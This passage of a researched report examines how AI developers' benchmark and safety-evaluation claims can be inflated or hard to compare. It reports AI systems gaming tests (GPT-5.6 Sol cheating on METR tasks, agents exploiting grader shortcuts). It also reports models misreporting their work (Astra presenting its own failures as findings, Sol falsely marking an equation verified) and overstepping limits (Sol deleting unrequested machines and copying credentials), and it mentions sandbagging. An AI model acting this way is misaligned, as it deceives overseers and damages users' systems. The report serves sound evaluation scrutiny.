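At high effort, Mavrin reran attempts in which the model ran out of room for its reasoning, which may have raised its score. He reports no such reruns at medium effort, where his results match OpenAI's just as closely. He did not test the larger model again, so his explanation for its 36-point gap is an inference, though a good one. As far as he knew, nobody had reproduced OpenAI's scores with tools by March 2026, seven months after the release. The scores for the smaller model were accurate, but outsiders could not confirm them without reconstructing what OpenAI had left out.

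Researchers at Amazon made a much larger comparison in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026). They built one harness and used it to run models from seven families on four benchmarks of coding and computer tasks. They ran each model on only some of the benchmarks, five times on each, and counted every failure against it, even those caused by faults in their own equipment. Their results matched, within the margin of error, 44 of the 66 published scores available for comparison, and beat another 17.

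Some of the 66 scores came from a benchmark's own leaderboard instead of a developer. The main comparison used 43 scores, all from developers' model cards, and Gupta and colleagues matched or beat 38 of them. Four of the five scores they couldn't reach were on SWE-Bench-Pro, whose public test files let a model look up later versions of the code it is supposed to repair.

This is strong evidence that developers' coding scores are attainable, but it does not show what an ordinary user would get. The researchers adapted their harness to each family of models, for example by telling Claude models to aim for a certain number of tool calls and hiding line numbers from Grok because the numbers confused it. They also aimed to match or beat the published scores, so they had a reason to keep adjusting the harness if their results fell short. Amazon sells access to some of these models through its cloud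 service and benefits when they look capable.

Gupta and colleagues also found a case in which accurate scores were not comparable. The benchmark Terminal-Bench 2 limits the time and memory a model may use, and removing the limits raised scores by roughly 5 to 10%. Most developers in the comparison reported scores with the limits, but Alibaba's Qwen team reported scores without them.

Differences of this size could explain much of Donahue's five-point gap. The gap is therefore better read as the effect of switching from test conditions a developer chooses to those an outsider applies to every developer than as the share of a score that is false. It still matters to buyers, since their own conditions may be closer to the outsider's.

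### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI presented a reasoning model called o3. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that "in aggressive test-time compute settings" the model could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Candid.Technology reports that the next-best model had solved only 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, published its own results two days later. The public model had solved about 10%, according to *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025).

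Epoch AI suggested that the scores might differ because OpenAI used a more powerful harness or more computing power, or because the two tests contained different problems. The November 2024 version of the benchmark had 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290 from a February 2025 version.

The change in the problem set is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the 290 problems included those 180, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the added problems would still have scored 15.5%. Chance cannot explain the gap either, because the standard error of a 10% score on 290 problems is under two percentage points.

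The main reason was probably that OpenAI had released a different model under the same name. ARC Prize had tested the earlier version on its own benchmark. BusinessGhana quotes ARC Prize as saying that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the public model for speed and real-world use, and that its benchmark results might therefore differ.

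Epoch AI's result therefore does not show that the December claim was false. OpenAI never released the version Chen described, so outsiders could not repeat his test. He mentioned that it used a lot of computing power, but listeners could not have known how much this contributed to the score or that customers would get less of it. The Navy made a similar mistake with the Mark 14, whose test torpedoes carried lighter heads than the torpedoes submarines fired in combat.

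OpenAI also had unusual access to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI can see all the problems and all the solutions except 50 that Epoch AI holds back. That access is a good reason to want an independent run, but it does not explain the fall from 25% to 10%, because any advantage from seeing the problems should have helped the later model too.

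### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies for Fortune magazine. These are some of the changes she found, with the figures from a later copy of OpenAI's page:

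| Result | 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | Next evening | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, new ExploitBench tasks | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

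Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest section, stayed at 97.6%, while Fable 5.1's fell by nearly ten points and then recovered. Astra's lead therefore grew from about 10 points to 20 before returning to 10. All the percentages for this test are consistent with a total of 41 problems, so Fable 5.1's fall would amount to four problems.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. The company said it had made corrections so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the setup is still changing. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility that developers rerun tests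 under different conditions to get higher scores.

Random variation could explain a small change, such as the rise in one of Astra's coding scores from 57.7% to 57.9%. It is unlikely to explain the hallucination rates, because two new runs would probably not return both models to exactly 4.2% and 12.2%. OpenAI was probably switching between results it already had. Those results could have come from different settings or grading rules, but the company did not say which.

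Some of the changes worked against Astra. Fable 5.1 and another Claude model each gained between one and two points on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical advice. The ExploitBench score for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, so Astra's 39% on the same tasks was 3.4 times Sol's score instead of seven times.

OpenAI gave two explanations of those ExploitBench scores. It told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that Sol's customers could not buy, which favours the lower figure. A footnote in the later copy of OpenAI's page attributes the 5.5% to a turn limit that real customers would not face, which favours the higher figure, although the table still shows the lower one.

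OpenAI also produced some of the rivals' scores itself. Forlini writes that such figures usually come from published leaderboards, but OpenAI states in its footnotes that it tested the Claude models on HealthBench, with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. The launch table did, however, include results unfavorable to Astra. Astra scored 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an independent average of many tests, behind Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and barely ahead of Sol at 60.9.

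### Two harnesses for one puzzle test

The announcement shown to journalists in advance said Astra had scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of puzzle games. The published version said 99.9%. A table from ARC Prize suggests where both numbers came from. With the harness that let it keep its hidden reasoning, Astra scored 98.6% at the maximum effort setting and 99.9% two settings lower. OpenAI's stated policy was to report the highest score at any effort setting, so it could have changed the number without running a new test.

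Choosing the best effort setting made little difference with that harness. Scores at the six settings ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the published score was 1.6 points above their average. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which makes the model rely on notes it writes for itself, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Astra scored higher with reasoning switched off in the first harness than at maximum effort in the second.

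OpenAI had a reasonable case for using the more generous harness. It changed two settings that any customer can use, and the company said the changes brought the test closer to real use and did not target ARC-AGI-3. Its best run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best run with the standard harness. The more generous harness shows what a customer can achieve with the developer's own features, while the standard one compares models under identical conditions. ARC Prize accepted that both are useful and said it would publish both results in future.

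OpenAI's comparison with other models is harder to defend. Its table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admitted that it had repeated the mismatched comparison in its earlier coverage.

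Astra still scores eight times as high as Sol in the fair comparison. Its advantage over Opus 5 is less certain. TNW reports that the chipmaker Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 completed every level. The gap between Astra and Opus 5 is about 70 points in OpenAI's table. It is 32 points with the standard harness, if Opus 5's score also came from that harness, and may be close to zero when both models have strong harnesses. This last comparison is also inexact, because Nvidia's harness may have helped the model more than OpenAI's two settings did.

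### How many scores anyone has checked

Donahue's data give a rough idea of how often a developer's score can be compared with an outside result. LLM Stats supplied 2,315 self-reported scores, and he got 194 usable pairs, or about one for every twelve scores. Some of the remaining scores may have had outside results that he could not match.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey of published results. Both of the Stanford researchers whom Forlini quoted worked on it. It covers 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% of which had results from only one party. That party was often not the developer, because the survey includes many results from public leaderboards. Agentic benchmarks test models on long tasks with tools, and the harness affects scores more on these than on other benchmarks. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results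 on agentic benchmarks, compared with 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

When more than one organisation reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the survey's threshold of 5% in 94 of 181 cases (52%). The threshold ignores random variation, and two honest runs of a short test can differ by that much, so a difference of this size does not show that either score was wrong. Reuel and colleagues reported a large difference in only 7.2% of all the combinations that had scores from several parties.

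Readers usually cannot work out why the scores differ. For 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the survey checked whether each had recorded basic settings, such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of this information on average, and the developers' contained none. Donahue's AI model may therefore have had very little information when it judged whether two tests had used the same method. Similarly, Reuel and Hardy told Forlini that the system card for Astra did not even give the number of questions in the internal test behind the hallucination rates, so nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the test.

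Developers seldom test their rivals' models properly either. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download, and found that only eight had rerun the models they used for comparison under a single setup. Two AI models classified the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. Individual classifications may be wrong, but the first two models agreed well on this question.

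### A confirmed score and a disputed ranking

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) reports that it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to check that it was running the model correctly. But it disagreed with DeepSeek about how the model compared with American ones. V4 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both then two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but only about level with GPT-5, then eight months old, on CAISI's benchmarks.

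CAISI's results for V4 and the strongest American model it tested show where the difference arose:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (coding, unpublished tasks) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, unpublished tasks) | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 32% |

V4 was fairly close behind on the two well-known public tests and far behind on the other three. CAISI belongs to a government that regards China as a rival in AI, so it has an interest in finding that Chinese models lag. It also built two of the three tests on which V4 was far behind. However, it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, used the same harness and computing budgets for every model, and rated V4 as the most capable Chinese model it had tested. Its harness may have suited some models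 better than others, but that would not easily explain why V4 came so close on one coding test and fell 34 points behind on another.

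## Inflation that a repeat run cannot detect

The Navy's depth recorder gave the same wrong reading every time because it shared a fault with the torpedo it was measuring. Repeating an AI benchmark can similarly confirm a misleading score. The developer may have published only the tests that suit its model, or submitted a special version of the model. The model may have seen the questions during training, or found a way to score points without doing the task. The test may also be faulty. In each case, an outsider who runs the same test on the same model will get about the same score.

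### Choosing which tests to publish

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when they announced new models in 2025. It found 231 benchmarks across 139 releases. Of the benchmarks, 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (39%) with only one model. Even the most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in only 47% of the releases it analysed. Buyers who compare two announcements may therefore find few tests in common.

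Developers' freedom to choose which tests they publish can make equal models look unequal. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but the gap between them varies from test to test with a standard deviation of five points. If one developer runs ten tests and publishes the three that favour its model most, it will show an average lead of about 5.3 points. The rival can do the same with three other tests. Repeating the published tests won't shrink these leads, as it would if the developers had picked their luckiest runs, because each model really is better at the tests its developer chose. DeepSeek V4 looked about six months more advanced on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported than on those the US government's testers chose.

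Developers had also helped to create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, and more than half dated from 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten that it had created. A developer that writes a test knows what earns a high score on it before any rival does. Developers still have good reasons to write new tests, since models soon master the old ones and few older tests cover long tasks with tools.

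Announcements can also make one result look like evidence of several abilities. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or the ability to act as an agent, and xAI changed the benchmark's label from coding to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Baack and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks now serve more as marketing than as standard measurements. Their data show that announcements are hard to compare, but are weaker evidence of motive, because developers with different products would choose different tests anyway. The study left out system cards, which often contain more results. It also couldn't count the tests that developers ran but didn't publish, so it doesn't estimate how much selection raised the scores.

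Announcements of mathematical discoveries have the same weakness. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because developers seldom disclose how many problems their models tried and failed to solve. To measure a success rate, they chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. They gave five AI systems $300 per problem and required computer-checked proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none.

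That result is consistent with the announcements. The announced solutions are real, and the people behind them could pick promising problems, spend more money and guide the model. The fixed test measures how often a model succeeds alone, at a set price, on problems someone else chose. Its estimate is imprecise, since two successes in 68 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 10%.

### Choosing which model to submit

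Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings. A model rated *d* points above another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, excluding ties.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the Arena let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the best. In one month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta had 27 private models on the site.

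If 27 versions of a model were equally good and chance gave their ratings a standard deviation of 15 points, the top rating would be about 30 points too high. The top-rated version would appear able to beat an identical model 54% of the time. More votes would gradually remove an advantage that came from luck, but not one that came from voters preferring a version's style. The number 27 alone does not show how Meta made its choice, since some of the models may have been early drafts or different sizes.

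Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena publish the score of every version, including private ones, and limit each developer to testing perhaps three versions at a time. The highest score among three equally good versions is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high, compared with 2.0 for the highest among 27.

Frequent testing also gives a developer more of the Arena's data, meaning the requests people typed and the answers they preferred. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of this data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 30% between them. When they increased the Arena's share of a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from the same kind of requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

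A repeat run would produce a win rate of 49.9% again. The experiment shows that training aimed at one kind of test can more than double a model's win rate on it, so such a gain is a poor guide to how much the model has improved elsewhere. Some of the gain may still be useful, because the requests came from real users. The experiment does not show how much any company gained on the Arena itself.

Most of the study's authors worked at Cohere, whose models the Arena ranks. They began it after noticing that the site was showing one of their models to voters less often than rival models, so they had a grievance as well as a commercial interest. They disclosed this, and tested private versions themselves to measure the benefit.

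The Llama 4 model that Meta entered publicly was an experimental version tuned for conversation, different from the one people could download. Meta denied training its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks to get better results. Both statements can be true, because a team can choose the best version for each benchmark without training any of them on the test questions. Repeating each test on the version Meta had used for it would have confirmed every score, but no single model available to customers had all those scores.

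### Questions the model has already seen

A model that has memorized an answer and a model that works it out can give the same reply. Public questions get into training data because developers collect much of the internet. Secret questions can leak too. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send every question to the developer, who can keep a copy.

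Fresh questions of the same difficulty can reveal inflation from memorized answers. If a model remembers the answers to a share *m* of a public test and can solve a share *t* of questions it has never seen, it will score *m* + (1 − *m*)*t* on the public test and *t* on the fresh one, a gap of *m*(1 − *t*). A model that remembers 40% of the answers and can solve half of the unseen questions scores 70% on the public test and 50% on the fresh one. If it can solve 95% of unseen questions instead, it scores 97% and 95%, a gap that would be hard to tell from chance. Fresh questions therefore reveal much less contamination once models have nearly mastered a test.

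Truong and colleagues recall an early comparison in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and none out of ten recent ones. Chance alone would produce that split about once in 185,000 tries, but the recent problems could have been harder. In 2024 researchers at the data company Scale AI addressed that objection by writing GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that matched a popular school arithmetic test in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time lost little.

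Matched comparisons are harder to make for the tests that matter now, because writing a second set of equally difficult questions is expensive. Many testers instead compare results on public tests with results on unpublished ones. DeepSeek V4 fell much further behind GPT-5.5 on unpublished tasks than on well-known public tests, which is what contamination would produce. But the unpublished tasks also required somewhat different skills, so the larger gap could reflect memorized public tests, a real weakness in those skills, or both.

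Contamination can inflate results even on open problems, which have no known answer for a model to remember. The published literature may already contain most of a solution, and experts can find it hard to judge whether a model has repeated that work or built on it. Adamczewski and Bloom list contamination as the one shortcoming that controlled testing does not fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on their Erdős problems, while OpenAI reported that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. This gap does not show that the model had memorised Tier 4. Mathematicians had tried and failed to solve the Erdős problems, so the two sets are far from matched.

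Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's questions secret while publishing its design, including what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. NIST has tested face-recognition software on secret images in roughly this way since at least 2006. Secrecy requires outsiders to trust whoever holds the questions. A company that runs a private benchmark may also sell services to the developers it ranks, and outsiders cannot check its questions for flaws.

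### Faulty questions and faulty grading

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic fields. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed its text-only chemistry and biology questions and, according to Baack and colleagues, found that published research directly contradicted the official answers to 29% of them (± 3.7 points). More than 60% of the mentions of the exam in 2025 announcements came after that review.

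Errors of this kind usually make scores too low. If 29% of the stored answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right will score only 71%. A score above 71% would be a warning sign, because the model's answers would have to match some of the wrong ones, perhaps because it saw them in training.

Correcting a test's faulty answers can still mislead readers in a developer's favour. A model that is right 90% of the time would score about 64% on the original test and 90% once the bad questions were removed, a gain of 26 points with no change to the model. A developer that compared its own score on the corrected test with a rival's score on the original would be comparing results from two different tests, even though a repeat run would reproduce both scores.

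Epoch AI revised its FrontierMath benchmark in 2026 to deal with faulty problems, even though expert mathematicians had written them, so scores from before and after the revision are not directly comparable. If the earlier inference about the number of problems is right, OpenAI's 98% on Tier 4 means 40 correct answers out of 41. At most one stored answer can then be wrong, unless the model reproduced an error. A near-perfect score is therefore some evidence that a test's answers are sound, although OpenAI's access to most of FrontierMath's solutions weakens that evidence.

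Reviewers have found flaws in other benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's latest reviews rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed". Epoch AI could not rate four more because too little information about them had been disclosed. Eight benchmarks are too few to represent the field, and Epoch AI may have picked ones it already doubted.

Faulty grading can also inflate a score directly. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that an invalid scoring rule can produce a misleading result even when the model does nothing strategic. A grader that gives credit for an empty file will do so on every run, so repeating the evaluation won't reveal the error.

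### Models that exploit the test

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs for the task. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

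METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In some cases the model got hold of hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
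|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

An invented example shows how the figures can differ so much. Suppose that a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it solves 20% honestly, cheats on 50% and fails the other 30%. Its success rate on the long tasks is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if testers discard those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. Testers fit a curve to such rates to find the time horizon, the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. If the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount each time the task length doubles, the three time horizons are 4 hours, 8.5 hours and about 1,250 hours. The last figure is so large because the success rate is still 70% on the longest tasks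 tested, so the curve reaches 50% only at a much greater length.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. But a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so the 11.3-hour estimate could be too low. It could also be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the upper end of the resulting interval exceeds five years of full-time work. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do.

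METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. An outside test meant to check the developer's claims therefore relied partly on the developer's own figures. METR was also working under a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI.

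METR thinks that the wording of the instructions and the prompts in the harness can change how often a model cheats. The same model could therefore cheat more in one careful tester's runs than in another's, and only testers who read the records of what it did would know how often it cheated.

Shao and colleagues searched for the same problem in 2,385 records of AI agents working on 15 benchmarks. They used an AI model to judge whether the test exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader then gave credit. They found evidence of exploitation in 67% of the records from the Frontier Science benchmark and on 67% of the tasks in another benchmark, AutoLab.

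Where a score obtained through a shortcut could be compared with one obtained without it, the difference was between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference of 1.00 means that the shortcut accounted for the entire score. These comparisons cover only cases in which a shortcut was available and a second score existed, so they don't justify subtracting 0.45 from agents' scores in general.

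Some of these agents broke no rules. One AutoLab task was to produce an efficient sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts a list in order. The task identified an optimal design with 60 comparisons that was already public. The agent submitted that design and received full marks, and the record shows no sign that it searched for its own solution. A customer might be happy with that, but the score does not show that the agent can discover such designs.

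### How much the developer has to intend

Developers have to do something deliberate in only two of the five cases:

| Cause of the misleading score | What the developer has to do | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Selected tests | Choose which results to publish | Tests that somebody else chose |
| Selected model | Submit the best of several versions, or a special one | Scores for every version, including the one on sale |
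| Contamination | Nothing, if the questions arrive with other web text | Fresh questions of the same difficulty |
| Faulty test | Nothing | Expert review of the questions and grading |
| Exploited test | Nothing | The record of how the model reached its answer |

Even the deliberate acts may not be meant to deceive. A company can't fit every result in a press release, and trying several versions of a product before launch is ordinary engineering. LeCun's account of Llama 4 comes closer to describing intentional inflation, because using a different version for each test doesn't help a customer who will get only one.

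In the other three cases, inflation that starts by accident can become deliberate. A developer may train on leaked questions without knowing it, but it acts deliberately if it finds them and still advertises the score. The same is true if it reads the records, sees that its model cheated and counts the attempts as successes. Outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a developer hid the problem or never looked for it.

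### High scores and unfinished work

A sound test with an honest score can still mislead a buyer who wants to know whether a model can do a job. Epoch AI examined this by giving models some of its own office tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that staff graded each piece of work by the criteria they would apply to a human employee's. The score is the share of criteria met, and 100% means that Epoch AI would be content to hand the task over to the model.

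In October 2026 the best two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier criteria. Staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about those models' abilities.

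Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Two Claude models matched a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre, but none of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests that AI graders would have scored the models higher.

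A model can average 82% and still finish no tasks, because one serious fault can spoil a piece of work. If a task had ten independent criteria and the model had an 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. It would need about a 93% chance on each to meet all ten half the time. Real criteria are not independent, and some matter more than others, but the average score will still be higher than the share of tasks a manager could accept unchanged.

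The study's October version had only 11 tasks, all from one small research organisation whose staff decided what counted as good. Epoch AI had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and now partly automates that work. Dropping tasks once models master them keeps the test useful for tracking progress, but the average then understates how much of the office's work AI can do, whereas a manufacturer's change to the denominator would overstate what its product can do.

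A second measure is the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared, and that Fable 5, an earlier model than those in Hong's study, later reached 15.8%. Some of that rise may have come from the testers' improvements to the harness.

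Even these projects may be easier than a job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and found their tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. They argue that progress on these tests should go with greater usefulness, but that a high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession. Someone would still have to decide what needs doing, gather the background and turn it into a brief.

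## What AI developers report about the safety of their own models

Leading AI developers usually use dangerous-capability evaluations to argue that a new model cannot do something harmful, or that safeguards will prevent people from using it to do harm.

### From a test to a decision to release

The developer picks a test to stand in for the dangerous ability, such as questions about virus experiments that went wrong. It then sets a threshold, often based on how well human experts do. If the model scores below the threshold, the developer concludes that the model lacks the ability. The developer can then release it without the safeguards that ability would require.

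The company that wants to sell a model chooses the tests and thresholds, does much of the testing and decides whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees these decisions.

Failures in a test are weak evidence that a model cannot do something. Suppose a model tries to break into 10 systems and has the same probability *p* of succeeding at each. It will fail every time with probability (1 − *p*)^10, which is still 5% when *p* is 26%. Ten failures therefore cannot rule out that the model would get into one system in four. With 30 failures, the highest success rate that could not be ruled out by the same 5% standard would fall to about 10%.

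Even this assumes that the testers got the model to perform at its best. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.4, scored 65% on 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print, well below the threshold of 80%. But GPT-5.4 had refused some questions or answered them only in part, and when OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 83.8%.

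OpenAI published both figures, but readers cannot tell from a score whether an evaluation had other weaknesses, such as a poor harness, too little time or sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations give only "a lower bound" on what a model can do.

Anthropic used to set numerical rules for testing effort, such as spending 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the company dropped them in October 2024. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date. Testers now have to match the effort they expect from potential attackers. This standard is closer to the real danger, but outsiders would find it harder to check because nobody knows exactly how hard an attacker would try.

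### The safety case for GPT-5.6

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026. It covers three models, of which Sol is the most capable. In biology, OpenAI's "High" level means that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create a known threat. "Critical" means that it could help an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or do all the engineering without human help. OpenAI used four tests for the first level and three for the second:

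| Level | What the model had to do | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Solve problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.5% |
| High | Correct errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 43.5% |
| High | Answer questions on hard-to-find laboratory knowledge | 80% | 84.1%, with refusals counted as correct |
| High | Correct errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.0% |
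| Critical | Predict how well altered virus shells will package | 0.600 | 0.529 |
| Critical | Find the one protein in five that binds to a target | 30% | Below threshold |
| Critical | Design DNA that binds better than a free program's designs | 90% of contests won | Below threshold |

OpenAI treated all three models as High because they passed three of the first four tests, and ruled out Critical because they passed none of the last three. The High rating was cautious, because the score of 84.1% is less than one standard error above its threshold, even with every refusal counted in the model's favour, and OpenAI says laboratory studies might still show the models to be less dangerous.

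The second judgement depends heavily on where OpenAI set the thresholds. A model could beat the free DNA-design program 85% of the time and still count as below Critical. OpenAI based that threshold and the one for proteins on a survey of 20 independent experts and the views of its own specialists. It calls the threshold for virus shells preliminary. Nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at these scores, and a different panel might have chosen different thresholds.

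OpenAI also rated the models High but not Critical in cybersecurity. To rule out Critical, it had Sol spend several days at a time searching for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. Sol found credible flaws and in some cases gained partial control of a program, but it did not produce a complete attack. The card omits the number of software projects and attempts, so readers cannot calculate which success rates these failures rule out.

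Outside test results in the card are broadly consistent with OpenAI's rating. The security company Irregular found that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws, and none of the nine hardest. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Sol completed a simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The simulated network was smaller and simpler than a real company's.

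OpenAI kept some of its evidence private. The card summarises an internal Safeguards Report that informed the decision to release the models, and leaves out details that might help attackers. OpenAI also withheld its scenarios for new biological threats, though it showed them to selected outsiders. OpenAI had good reasons for this secrecy, but it means the public can't judge whether the full evidence supports the conclusion.

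The card also contains several admissions that could put customers off. A user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, and when it could not find them, it deleted work on three others without asking. In another case, it found and copied login credentials that nobody had told it to use. It edited an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was false. OpenAI reports seeing the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". In simulations of its use inside OpenAI, Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI says the rate remained low.

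These admissions are more believable than a favourable score because OpenAI had little to gain from inventing them. They are also a reason to check the company's other evidence carefully. OpenAI says Sol has significantly accelerated its internal development work, and a model that reports false results to researchers could introduce errors into the evidence about its successors unless people catch them.

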